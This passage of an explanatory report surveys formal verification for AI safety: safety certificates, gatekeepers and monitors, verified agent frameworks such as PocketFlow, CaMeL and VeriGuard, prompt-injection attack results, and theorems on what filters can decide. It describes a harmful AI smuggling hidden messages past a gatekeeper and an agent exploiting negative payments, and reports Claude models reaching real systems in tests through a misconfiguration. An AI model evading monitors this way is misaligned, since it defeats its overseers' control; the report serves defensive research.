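The range from −0.6 to 0.6 can then serve as the certificate, the object whose existence implies that the controller is safe. The verifier checks three things:

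1. The grid starts inside the range.
2. The range contains no forbidden state, since 0.6 is less than 1.
3. No step can leave the range. The next deviation is at most 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.15 + 0.1, which is 0.55.

If no single step can take the grid out of the range, a grid that starts inside will stay there for ever. The check therefore covers any number of seconds and every pattern of demand that the model allows, which no amount of testing could do. Finding a suitable range is harder than checking one. A range of −0.4 to 0.4, for example, would have failed because one step could take the grid to 0.45.

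A real grid has thousands of interacting variables, so nobody could guess its certificate. In *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of a British research programme, Nora Ammann (2026) proposes training neural networks to act as certificates. The classical certificate is a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number that falls as the system settles, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. AI does the difficult search for such a function, and a small trusted program checks the result and rejects bad certificates, so nobody has to trust the AI.

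### When no proof is found

If the search finds no certificate, the operator can keep the old controller. A system that is already running is harder to handle, because switching off the controller of a power grid or a moving car is dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) describes the black-box simplex architecture, which does not require a proof that the AI controller will always be safe. Instead, a monitor checks that each correction the AI proposes would leave the grid in a state from which a simple, cautious backup controller could still rescue it. The verifier has to look only a short time ahead.

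Say the backup takes one second to switch on and then halves the deviation every second. It can rescue the grid from any deviation up to 0.9, because demand can add at most 0.1 before the backup starts. Suppose the deviation is 0.5. If the AI proposes a correction of +0.2, perhaps because it expects demand to rise, the worst next state is 0.8, and the monitor allows it. If the AI proposes +0.4, the worst next state is 1.0, which is above the 0.9 limit, so the monitor blocks it and the backup takes over. The monitor therefore refuses by default. It blocks some corrections that would have turned out well, but it never has to predict what the AI will do.

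The monitor can also check the world model. If the frequency moves by more than the model allows, the model is wrong and the backup should take over. This works well for slow drift but badly for sudden shocks. If the frequency is already off by 0.6 hertz and a power station failure shifts it by another 0.5, the deviation reaches 1.1 hertz before the monitor can respond.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how model error weakens a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and the system takes one step a second, the guarantee is about 99.6% for an hour, 92% for a day and close to zero for a year. They suggest deploying systems for limited periods and verifying them again before each renewal. But 24 one-hour guarantees of 99.6% multiply to the same 92%,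 so renewal helps only if each new check catches errors in the model.

### Proof as the only path to control

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go much further than the 2024 paper, arguing in *Provably safe systems* that only proof can guarantee control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most work. However intelligent a system becomes, it can't prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. If no proof of safety exists, they think malicious AGIs will very probably find and exploit the weaknesses.

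Tegmark and Omohundro's plan has three steps. AI first discovers useful algorithms and knowledge. AI then rewrites these as proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which a program comes with a proof that it meets its specification. Finally, a worldwide standard ensures that powerful hardware runs only code with a verified proof. Secure devices would apply the same test to physical actions, so a drone wouldn't fly and a DNA synthesis machine wouldn't run without a proof of safety. This would also stop misuse, since a malicious user couldn't make a machine do what it provably cannot do. Tegmark and Omohundro compare the scheme to drug approval, with hardware in place of the regulator.

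They expect that the deployed programs will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings seem too messy to verify. This would be a large sacrifice, because the verified program would lack any skill that people have but cannot write down as an algorithm. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Singapore Consensus* that a physicist could write down an algorithm for steering a rocket but not the procedure by which they recognise their own mother.

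One of their 2023 predictions, that AI would become good at finding proofs, has held up very well. Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that in September 2026 OpenAI's technology took less than a week to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

The claim that there is only one path is less convincing. A missing proof means only that nobody has ruled out a weakness. The argument is strongest for software exposed to attackers who can search it tirelessly, and weaker for systems where several imperfect safeguards might make an attack impractical. Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote the 2024 paper, which recommends a mix of methods and says that Guaranteed Safe AI may not be the only route to quantitative guarantees.

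### Whether a model can cover the physical world

Andrew Dickson, whose critique Ammann quotes at length, objects that proofs apply to models, which are severe simplifications of reality. Engineers proved that the Perseverance Mars lander's software would run as designed, but their proof didn't cover the landing itself, or even a short circuit in the lander's computer. Dickson adds that a useful model would need detailed data about the starting state of the world, which nobody can collect.

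Ammann accepts that every guarantee is about a model and replies that a sound model is enough. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without complete starting data. A sound model can also leave out fine detail. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to win matches against people. But Ammann concedes that this simplification had no certified error bound, so the robot is evidence that simple models can be useful, not that anyone can prove them sound.

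Making a model sound can also make safety harder to prove, as in the grid example. Suppose the engineers widen the range for w to allow for bigger shocks. Even if the network stays as close to its target over the whole permitted range, this kind of certificate fails once w can exceed 0.35, because one step from the edge could then cross the limit. It therefore can't prove safety in a model that includes the loss of a power station, where w is 0.5. The operator would need faster reserves or a looser specification.

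Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general answer to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. They argue that if AI systems can carry out elaborate plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This overlooks that an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a sound model has to cover every plan, including those nobody has thought of.

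The dispute is most concrete over DNA synthesis. Dickson says that predicting whether a virus is harmful would require simulating a whole human body. Ammann replies that it is enough to ask whether any of the virus's proteins can help it enter a human cell. A program could compare each viral protein with each protein on the surface of human cells and model their contact within a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which Ammann accepts for the sake of caution. Such a test is beyond current abilities, and it would miss a toxin that does its damage from outside the cell.

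Omohundro, in a comment beneath Ammann's post, says that the 2023 paper was never meant to propose that a machine work out which sequences are safe. Instead, a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. This specification is far more practical, but it is a retreat from the paper, which says that AI for biochemical design would refuse any design not provably safe for humans. With a list, the board decides what is safe, and research on new sequences has to wait for its approval.

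Dickson also doubts that anyone could confirm that the machine in front of them matches the one described in a proof, with no hidden backdoor or manufacturing defect. In reply, Ammann proposes binding proofs to hardware with cryptographic authentication, which the 2026 thesis still lists as needing further work. The objection matters because attackers have already broken some formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their chips, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge.

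### Whether the difficulty has only moved

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing tool with about a million users, and likes formal verification. But in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues that a world model mostly moves the safety problem elsewhere, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality, which is partly unknown. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent the time listing specific threats and asking directly why each would or wouldn't succeed.

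Ammann replies that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that in a world model they are at least written down where others can challenge them. This is an advantage, because a regulator can dispute the figure of 0.1 in the grid model, whereas the assumptions inside a trained chatbot are not written down anywhere. But written assumptions can be just as wrong as unwritten ones, and people may trust a proof built on them more than they should.

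Hatfield-Dodds also says that even a small language model has far too many weights to verify. Ammann and Omohundro largely agree. Instead of verifying the weights of large models, they propose a gatekeeper between the model and the world, which requires a proof with each proposed action and blocks any action whose proof fails.

A harmful AI could also get hidden messages past a gatekeeper through its choice among several valid answers. Ammann suggests proving that an answer is correct and unique. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit, less than consensus sampling allows. But few practical problems have a unique answer. A grid controller that picks one of 1,000 acceptable corrections each second could convey about ten bits a second. For such cases, Ammann would cap the information in the choice. One commenter asked what share of economically valuable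 work could meet conditions like these, but nobody in the thread gave an estimate.

The two sides disagree most about whether people will accept AI that works only in this way. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that explicit software won't match machine learning at what it does best, and that anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action to take next. Omohundro replies that an AI which accepts formal problems and returns solutions with proofs can solve any problem people want solved. But such an AI can't solve problems that nobody can state formally. Ammann likewise thinks Guaranteed Safe AI isn't promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open, and recommends it for electrical grids, supply chains and other fields that science understands well.

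In a comment on Ammann's replies, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates discuss closed, well-understood domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, but dangerous general AI when arguing that it is important. Hatfield-Dodds also calls the proposals "vaporware", says it is unrealistic to hope for useful, sound models of the kind Ammann describes, and argues that runtime monitoring would be pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. The point about monitoring seems mistaken, because the guarantee depends on the model and the monitor checks the model. The complaint about scope is harder to answer. Ammann's best response is that securing power, water and computer systems would limit the damage a dangerous AI could do, even if the AI itself came with no proof. Hatfield-Dodds asked for a demonstration, and the best-funded attempt to provide one has since changed course.

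### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed the Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. The programme's original aim, set out in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could run valuable physical systems under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped that success would build a consensus that powerful AI should affect the world only through verified gatekeepers.

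ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced in November that the agency had dropped the programme's machine-learning part, which would have paid a team to develop AI specialised in using the programme's tools. Dalrymple, then the director, explained that general models were advancing so quickly that they would probably acquire these skills anyway, and that ARIA would more likely than not have chosen none of the applicants. The programme would instead broaden its toolkit for writing and checking mathematical models. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and air traffic control that now run over the internet.

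ARIA then also cancelled a second round of funding for physical applications, which include energy grids. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the plan had rested on the hypothesis, since proved false, that developers might not release high-risk dual-use AI openly. First-round projects continued, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains whose team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry. Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became technical adviser.

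Ammann's May 2026 thesis confirms the new direction. The £18 million once meant for machine learning goes to the toolkit instead, and Ammann judges that an early international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme runs until the end of 2027 and now concentrates on cybersecurity.

ARIA gave up the gatekeeper plan for reasons of timing and politics, so these changes don't refute the mathematics, but they do narrow what the programme can show. A verified firewall would protect a grid from attackers, but it wouldn't test whether a powerful AI can run the grid safely under a gatekeeper. One commenter on Ammann's replies had already objected that better software security, though welcome, is not really an AI safety agenda. Others answered that no AI company could yet stop a determined state from stealing its models, which could then run without a gatekeeper.

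### The falling cost of software proofs

Proofs about software avoid much of the argument over world models, because a program's behaviour follows from rules that people wrote. For decades the obstacle was the labour required. seL4, the small core of an operating system, is the standard example. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), its verification took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. In a US defence research programme, seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers when installed in real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter.

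Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that AI will change these economics because language models are unusually well suited to writing proofs. A small, verified checker rejects every invalid proof and makes the model try again, so the model can invent nonsense without doing harm. An early sign is *lf-lean*, in which the verification company Theorem describes a translation of 1,276 formal statements, each with a proof that the translation was faithful. AI completed 97% of them unaided, and people spent about two days on the six hardest before AI finished the rest. Theorem estimates that the proofs alone would have taken people two and a half years of work.

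In May 2026, Yao wrote in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* that cost kept verified code rare in production. Five months later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude, in a joint project with Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

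The project started from existing fuzz tests, which run a library on generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned each test into a mathematical statement that no permitted input would cause a crash, then proved it for the compiled code. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. Claude also repaired the bugs it found and proved the repaired versions. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* lists several bugs that years of testing had missed, including one in an image decoder that appears only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory.

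Claude's no-crash proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test calls into a library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs apply only to inputs smaller than 64 megabytes and to programs running on a mathematical model of the Linux operating system and of a RISC-V processor. The programs run only one thread, so the proofs don't cover faults that arise when several parts of a program run at once.

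Within these limits, the proofs show that a program exits normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, but not that it produces the right output. An image decoder that turned every picture upside down would pass unless the test checked for that. seL4's proof shows the much stronger property that the kernel behaves as its specification describes, so comparing the 123 libraries with seL4's 20 person-years overstates how much the labour has fallen. The reduction is still very large, and it answers much of the old complaint that proofs take too much labour.

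Dickson predicted that AI would help with proofs sooner than with models and specifications, and so far the evidence mostly supports this. Clark Barrett, a co-author of the 2024 paper, now runs a company that uses AI to verify software. Metz reports that someone must first write down how an application should behave, and that designers can't foresee everything that happens once people use it.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment on 21 known logic bugs, which are cases where software breaks a rule it should follow. Claude Mythos 5 tried to write informal proofs that the code was correct and looked for the points where they failed. It found all 21 bugs when the researchers stated the rule that each one broke, but eight when it had to work out the rules from the code.

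Models are getting better at inferring rules. In a test using a different method, where models reviewed the code without being given the rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of that gain may come from memory, because newer models could recall many of the older bugs from their training. Of the nine bugs that no model recalled, Mythos 5.2 found five. The researchers could score these guesses because each bug had a published fix, so they could run the program with and without it. But someone who asks an AI to write the rules for a power grid has no corrected version to compare them with.

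## Proving what an agent's software will not carry out

A verifier can check a program's code against a rule about which commands the program may send, without needing a model of a power grid. Some researchers therefore prove properties of the ordinary software that carries out an agent's requests, rather than of the AI model or the physical world. This is a more realistic aim now that AI has made software proofs much easier to produce.

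A language model can't move money or delete a file by itself. It writes text, and a surrounding program called the agent framework turns that text into a request and carries it out. The guarantee that Moon and Varshney proved for PocketFlow covers only the framework.

### Typed actions and the theorem

One approach gives every action a fixed type, which works like a form with labelled fields. A payment, for example, might have one field for the recipient and one for the amount. The framework has to turn the model's text into one of these forms before any action can run, so an agent can't request an action that has no form.

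Moon and Varshney wrote the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They represented the AI as a procedure with no body and specified only the type of action it returns, so the proof has to work for every action of that type.

The proof compares two descriptions of the framework. One is short and states what the framework ought to do, while the other is detailed and follows the working code. In both, each action a moves the framework from a state s to a new state and produces an event e. The event is either an outside effect or a record that the framework did nothing. The policy Π is a statement about the old state, the action, the event and the new state. The theorem has two conditions:

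1. The short description obeys the policy for every possible sequence of actions.
2. Every step of the detailed description matches a step of the short one with the same action, and if the short step obeys the policy, so does the detailed one.

If both conditions hold, then for any sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂ … that an AI requests,

Π(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) is true at every step i

The proof is by induction. The two descriptions start in matching states and each step keeps them matching, so every run of the detailed description has a counterpart in the short one. No run of the short description breaks the policy, so no run of the detailed one does either.

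Applying this to a working agent requires an assumption that Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, which is that everything the agent can do to the outside world passes through the checked interface and appears in the proof as an event. If the agent can also open a network connection directly, the theorem does not cover what it does over that connection. Users also have to trust the policy, the Dafny verifier and compiler, and the code that turns the model's text into typed actions.

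### An agent that pays suppliers

Suppose a company lets an agent pay two approved suppliers, Acme and Bolt, up to a total of $500 a day. The state is the amount paid so far today, T, which starts at zero. The only action that moves money is Pay(r, x), where r is the recipient and x is the amount in dollars. The framework makes the payment if

r is approved, x > 0 and T + x ≤ 500

and then adds x to T. Otherwise it pays nothing and leaves T alone. At midnight it resets T to zero. The agent has no action that changes the list, the limit or the clock.

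| Paid so far today | Request | Decision | Paid afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | Pay Acme $300 | Pay | $300 |
| $300 | Pay Zenith $50 | Reject, because Zenith is not approved | $300 |
| $300 | Pay Acme $250 | Reject, because the total would be $550 | $300 |
| $300 | Pay Bolt $200 | Pay | $500 |

To prove that T never exceeds 500, the verifier checks that this is true at the start and that no step can make it false. The framework makes a payment only after checking that the new total, T + x, is at most 500. If it rejects a payment, T stays the same. At midnight, T resets to zero. The limit therefore holds after any number of requests, whatever the agent's reasons for making them. The framework also checks the list before every payment, so no money can go to anyone who isn't on it.

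A working system would probably store a ledger of separate payments instead of a single total. The short description could still use T, and it would match the ledger whenever today's entries add up to T. The proof would have to show that each change to the ledger keeps the two matched.

The condition x > 0 is easy to forget. Without it, an agent that had already paid out $500 could request a payment of −$400 to Acme. The new total would be $100, so the framework would accept the request. If the bank ignored the negative payment, the agent could then pay out another $400, for a total of $900 in one day. A proof that T stays at or below 500 would still succeed, even though T would no longer measure the money that had left the account.

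Even the correct rule permits harm. If a dishonest employee at Acme sends invoices for goods that never arrive, the agent could pay out $500 a day, or $15,000 in 30 days, without breaking the rule. The agent could also leave Bolt unpaid until Bolt stopped delivering, because the theorem limits what the framework does but doesn't require it to act.

### What Moon and Varshney verified in PocketFlow

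PocketFlow is a framework of about 100 lines whose checked interface has four kinds of action. Under its policy, the agent may read files only inside its workspace folder, may call only tools on an approved list (a form of refusal by default), and must stop after a set number of steps. Moon and Varshney compiled the verified Dafny code into Python and ran it on a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions. The compiled code recorded only permitted events.

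These rules are narrower than they sound. The published lemma requires that a file's path begin with the name of the workspace. The path /workspace/../payroll begins that way but leads out of the folder, so the rule protects other files only if other code resolves such paths first. *L3M* (2026), which describes another agent framework with machine-checked proofs, acknowledges that its theorem about file paths depends on path resolution and the file system. The PocketFlow tool rule restricts which tools the agent calls, but not the arguments it passes to them. The method can also restrict arguments, as in the payment example, but only if someone writes rules for them.

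Claude models wrote the specification and the proofs in a process with seven phases:

1. Map the routes that the agent's workflow can take.
2. Write down the types of its inputs and actions.
3. Generate the specification, including the policy and the way the two descriptions match.
4. Check that the specification is not empty.
5. Run the Dafny verifier.
6. If verification fails, classify the failure.
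7. Repair the proof and return to phase 4.

An AI that can see the code may write a specification that only describes what the code already does, and any code would satisfy a specification written that way. Moon and Varshney therefore hide the code from the model while it derives the safety property. Later steps can see the code but can't weaken the property.

The emptiness check has three parts. The specification must be valid Dafny. The proof must fail when its main content is removed, since otherwise the specification requires nothing. The proof must also fail when a model inserts a plausible mistake into it.

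Moon and Varshney tried the process on two workflows, a file-reading agent and one that looks up documents before answering, each with and without hiding the code from the model. Every specification passed the three checks, and Dafny verified each route in at most 2.5 seconds. But one of the passing specifications contained a rule that restricted nothing. The template for the document workflow had a list of tool calls but no list of documents. When the model couldn't see the code, it recorded each document as a tool call, so the approved list applied. When it could see the code, it left the list of tool calls empty. The rule "every tool call is approved" was then met because there were no tool calls, and nothing limited which documents the agent could read. Moon and Varshney want an additional check that each rule applies to something that can happen.

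They have not yet tried larger frameworks, which may have dozens of kinds of action. They also point out that the guarantee means little for a framework with an action like "run this command", because a single command can do almost anything.

### CaMeL, VeriGuard and AgentSpec

Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in 2025 to defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent reads. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT* that CaMeL divides the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model reads untrusted material but has no tools and can only return values, such as the amount on an invoice. Hidden text in the invoice might change that amount, but it can't add a step to the plan. CaMeL also labels each value with its source and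 who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the labels and allows or denies the call.

CaMeL has no formal proof, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports gaps in its tracking. For example, a program can reveal a secret by leaving a variable unchanged. Suppose it changes a public variable only when a bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable keeps its old value and its public label, so the program can use that value to decide whether to send an email, which reveals that the balance is high.

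*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) gives CaMeL's original results on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and messaging tasks with planted attacks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, against 84% for an undefended agent. Later tests found a much larger drop in task completion. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version on the full set and recorded no successful attacks in 629 attempts, but it completed only 29 of 97 tasks without an attack. The adaptation may explain some of those failures. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) tested CaMeL with and without its policies on 21 tasks in the messaging program Slack. Depending on the model, CaMeL completed 13 to 17 tasks without policies and 4 to 6 with them. Garby and colleagues, who ran that test, think many of the tasks need data flows that no secure policy would allow, and they suggest asking the user to confirm those flows.

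Garby and colleagues built an alternative on a language with a machine-checked proof about information flow. Roughly, the proof shows that changing data an observer may not see cannot change what the observer sees, except by affecting whether the program finishes. With GPT-5.2, their agent completed 36 of 48 attempts at banking tasks, compared with 18 of 48 for CaMeL with its policies on. Their agent can declare certain untrusted data acceptable for a particular use, but only before it sees any outside data. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. Both times, the user had asked the agent to follow payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

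*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to spare users from writing policies by hand. A user states a rule in ordinary language, and a language model turns it into a Python function that allows or denies actions, along with formal conditions the function must meet. A verifier, Nagini, then proves that the function meets them. But the conditions may not express what the user meant, and Miculicich and colleagues say that users must check them by hand. A language model also fills in the function's inputs when the agent runs. If a rule allows payments only to Acme, and the model gives Acme as the recipient of a payment to Zenith, the verified function will approve the payment.

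The VeriGuard tests used four models and several kinds of attack. Without a defence, attacks succeeded between 50% and 64% of the time on average, and VeriGuard reduced the rate to 0%. A simpler guard that asked a language model whether each action broke the policy also reached 0%, but its task completion rate was about 12 to 23 percentage points lower. On one model, VeriGuard reached 0% before the researchers added formal verification. The results show that VeriGuard intervenes precisely, but not how much formal verification contributes.

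*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a language for writing rules for agents, but no proof. Each rule names a triggering event, a condition and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. In one example, the agent must ask before sending money to anyone outside the user's family. In tests with an agent that controls a robot, hand-written rules stopped every hazardous task, while the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

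The systems' task-completion figures come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the systems. The VeriGuard figures compare an agent that is not under attack with a defended agent under attack.

| System | What it checks | Strength of the guarantee | Tasks completed without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified PocketFlow | File paths, tool names and number of steps | Machine-checked proof for every sequence of typed actions | Not reported |
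| CaMeL | Where the data in each tool call came from | Protection by design, with no machine-checked proof | 84% and 77% originally; 16 and 6 of 21 Slack tasks with Claude Opus 4.8 |
| VeriGuard | Each action, using a generated function | Proof that the function meets conditions a model wrote | From 61.7% and 63.3% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 99.8% and 85.1% (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| AgentSpec | Each triggering event, using written rules | Test results only | 58.6% and 54.3% |

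### Harms outside the proof

A program can easily check the recipient of a payment against a list, but the body of an email is harder to check. An agent that is allowed to send email can send a threat, a lie or instructions for making a weapon, and each is a valid action of the permitted type. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation from their method for this reason. A designer could limit the agent to a few standard messages, but that would make the agent much less useful.

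Permitted actions can also combine to cause harm. An agent allowed to read a customer file and upload reports could leak the file by doing both. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for agents that run arbitrary commands. Tether first runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and observes which files and network addresses it uses. If the agent copies a sensitive file into a report, Tether treats the report as sensitive too and blocks an upload that it would have allowed before the copy. The policies are written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, so a designer can prove, for example, that an agent never uses the network after reading a sensitive file, however many steps it takes.

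On two sets of coding tasks, Tether blocked every attack that its tracking covered and wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. Sistla and colleagues exclude attacks that break no data-flow rule, and their proofs depend on Tether correctly inferring what each command did. A policy also has to track the right total, because two agents with separate $500 daily limits can pay out $1,000 a day between them.

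Some rules require an action instead of forbidding one. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a rule that an agent must eventually resolve or escalate every security incident it handles. A monitor that only blocks actions can't enforce such a rule, so their CaMeLoT system checks each plan before any of it runs. If any path through the plan would break a rule, the system has the model write a new plan. The check simplifies loops, so it can also reject safe plans.

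All these systems depend on good rules. Wang and colleagues asked OpenAI's model o1 to write rules for AgentSpec. The model's rules stopped 87% of risky code, but one meant to protect important configuration files covered only the files named in its examples. Another banned a robot from pouring any liquid, even to water a plant.

Problems in the surrounding system can also stop a correct proof from applying. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) distinguishes between what Lean has checked and the assumptions needed to apply it to a running system. The payment proof assumes that the framework handles one request at a time. If the running total T is $300 and the framework checks two $200 payments at once, both pass and the total reaches $700. Moon and Varshney's model leaves out such timing problems and faults in the operating system and hardware, and they recommend running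 the verified framework inside a sandbox that isolates it from the rest of the computer. Sandboxes can fail too. Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw disclosed in April 2026, had existed for nearly a decade and let a program gain privileges it should not have had.

In September 2026, Anthropic described four security tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. A misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet, although their instructions said they were offline. A safety proof that assumed no internet connection would not have applied to those tests.

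## What no filter or refusal rule can guarantee

Some limits on these defences would remain even if every assumption behind them were true. Several theorems establish limits on filters and refusal rules, but each holds only under particular conditions.

### Policies that no algorithm can decide

Amer and colleagues prove when a guard can be exact, blocking every forbidden output and passing every permitted one. They assume that the model can emit any finite string, given the right prompt and the right random choices. Their theorem has two parts:

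1. An exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, which means that some algorithm always finishes and correctly reports whether a string is forbidden.
2. If the policy is undecidable, every guard gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many outputs, and every sound guard blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

If an algorithm decides the policy, that algorithm can serve as an exact guard. Conversely, a program can use an exact guard to decide whether any string w is forbidden. The guard examines an output together with its prompt, so the program first tries every combination of prompt and random choices, in a fixed order, until the model writes w. This search always ends because the model can emit any string. The program then gives the guard that prompt and w, and the verdict is correct because the guard is exact. An undecidable policy therefore cannot have an exact guard.

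Any guard for an undecidable policy must be wrong on infinitely many strings. If it were wrong on only finitely many, say 1,000, a programmer could list those strings and reverse the verdict on each, and the corrected guard would decide the policy. A sound guard never passes a forbidden output, so all of its errors are permitted outputs that it blocks.

A policy against programs that do damage when run is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it breaks the policy. Suppose a program runs another program, P, and then deletes a company's database. It deletes the database if and only if P eventually stops. A guard that always classified such programs correctly could therefore determine whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to almost every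 policy that judges programs only by their behaviour. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applied the theorem to the output of language models.

Suppose a program searches for whole numbers that would disprove Fermat's Last Theorem and deletes a database if it finds any. The program is harmless, but nobody knew this for certain until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s. Before then, a guard would have had to either block a safe program or allow one that nobody could prove safe.

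| What the policy forbids | Does an exact guard exist? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any phrase on a fixed list | Yes | A simple program can search for the phrases |
| Programs that do damage within their first million steps | Yes | The guard can run each program for a million steps in isolation |
| Programs that ever do damage | No | The guard would have to determine whether any program stops |
| False statements of arithmetic | No | Gödel's incompleteness theorem |
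| False statements of arithmetic that use only addition | Yes | An algorithm can settle all of them |
| Messages that would lead an ideal reader to do harm | No | The reader carries out any program exactly, so the policy is as hard as the one on programs |

The result in the last row assumes a reader with unlimited time and memory, so Amer and colleagues warn that it is not a theorem about persuading people.

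It follows from the theorem that a rule like Tegmark and Omohundro's, which runs a program only if it comes with a valid proof of safety, must refuse infinitely many safe programs, however good AI becomes at finding proofs. A computer can list all the damaging programs by running every program for longer and longer and noting which ones do damage, but no algorithm can list all the safe ones. A computer can, however, list every valid proof, and therefore every program that has one. If this list left out only finitely many safe programs, adding them by hand would produce a complete list of safe programs, which cannot exist.

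Amer and colleagues also show that if a policy is undecidable, even a guard that makes random choices is wrong at least half the time on some output. And if a policy forbids infinitely many strings, no single algorithm can determine whether any given guard is sound from its code. A regulator could still demand a proof that a particular guard is sound.

### What the theorem leaves possible

Every real chatbot has a maximum output length, so it can produce only finitely many outputs and the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. In principle, a table of all the forbidden outputs would be an exact guard, but it would usually be far too large to build. Amer and colleagues prove that if the policy is undecidable, no single algorithm can produce the right guard for every length limit. They note that this doesn't show that an exact guard for one particular limit would need a lot of computation.

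The theorem also sets no minimum average error rate, because a guard can err on infinitely many strings that together rarely occur. Suppose a finite list of strings accounts for 99.9% of what a model writes in ordinary use. A guard that passes the permitted strings on the list and blocks everything else is sound, and it wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of outputs. Such a guard exists for any policy, but somebody has to classify every string on the list, and no single algorithm can do that for every possible list.

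A low average error says little about attackers. If a fraction α of uses come from attackers, each obtains a forbidden output with probability σ, and each such output does at least λ in damage, the expected loss per use is at least

α × σ × λ

If one user in 10,000 is an attacker, attacks succeed half the time and each success causes damage of 1,000,000, the average loss is at least 50 per use, however accurate the guard is for everyone else. Amer and colleagues conclude that a rule defined by an output's meaning or effect should state a tolerated error rate, the expected pattern of use and the kind of attacker.

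A guard can often enforce a policy exactly if it watches a program run instead of judging its text in advance. Amer and colleagues call such a guard a monitor, and prove that an exact one exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which sequences of actions are forbidden. This is easy when the policy names the harmful actions. A monitor could let the Fermat program search for ever and stop it only if it tried to delete the database. Limits on an agent's actions, such as the spending cap, can be proved because the monitor doesn't have to predict what the agent will do. As in those proofs, every action must pass through the monitor.

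Monitors lose this advantage when the harm lies in a program's output. An agent may write a file and email it, both ordinary actions, but the file could contain a damaging program. To decide whether to allow the email, the monitor would have to determine whether the program is harmful, which is the original undecidable problem. A monitor on the recipient's computer could still stop the damage when the program runs.

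The same distinction between one program and all programs answers a more sweeping argument by Alfonseca and colleagues, who used the halting problem in 2021 to argue that nobody could contain a superintelligent AI. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). No procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, no method can check every program, but engineers regularly prove things about particular ones. Claude's proofs for 123 software libraries are recent examples.

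Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply by assuming that a superintelligent machine might run arbitrary programs as part of its work, so that proving it safe would mean proving all of them safe. CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and that solving the problems people care about doesn't require running them. This is logically right, but today's coding agents routinely write and run new programs. Engineers would have to restrict them to programs that a verifier can handle, or rely on a monitor. CSER also accepts that a system can be predictable in principle and still have consequences that nobody foresees.

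### Locks that a filter cannot open in time

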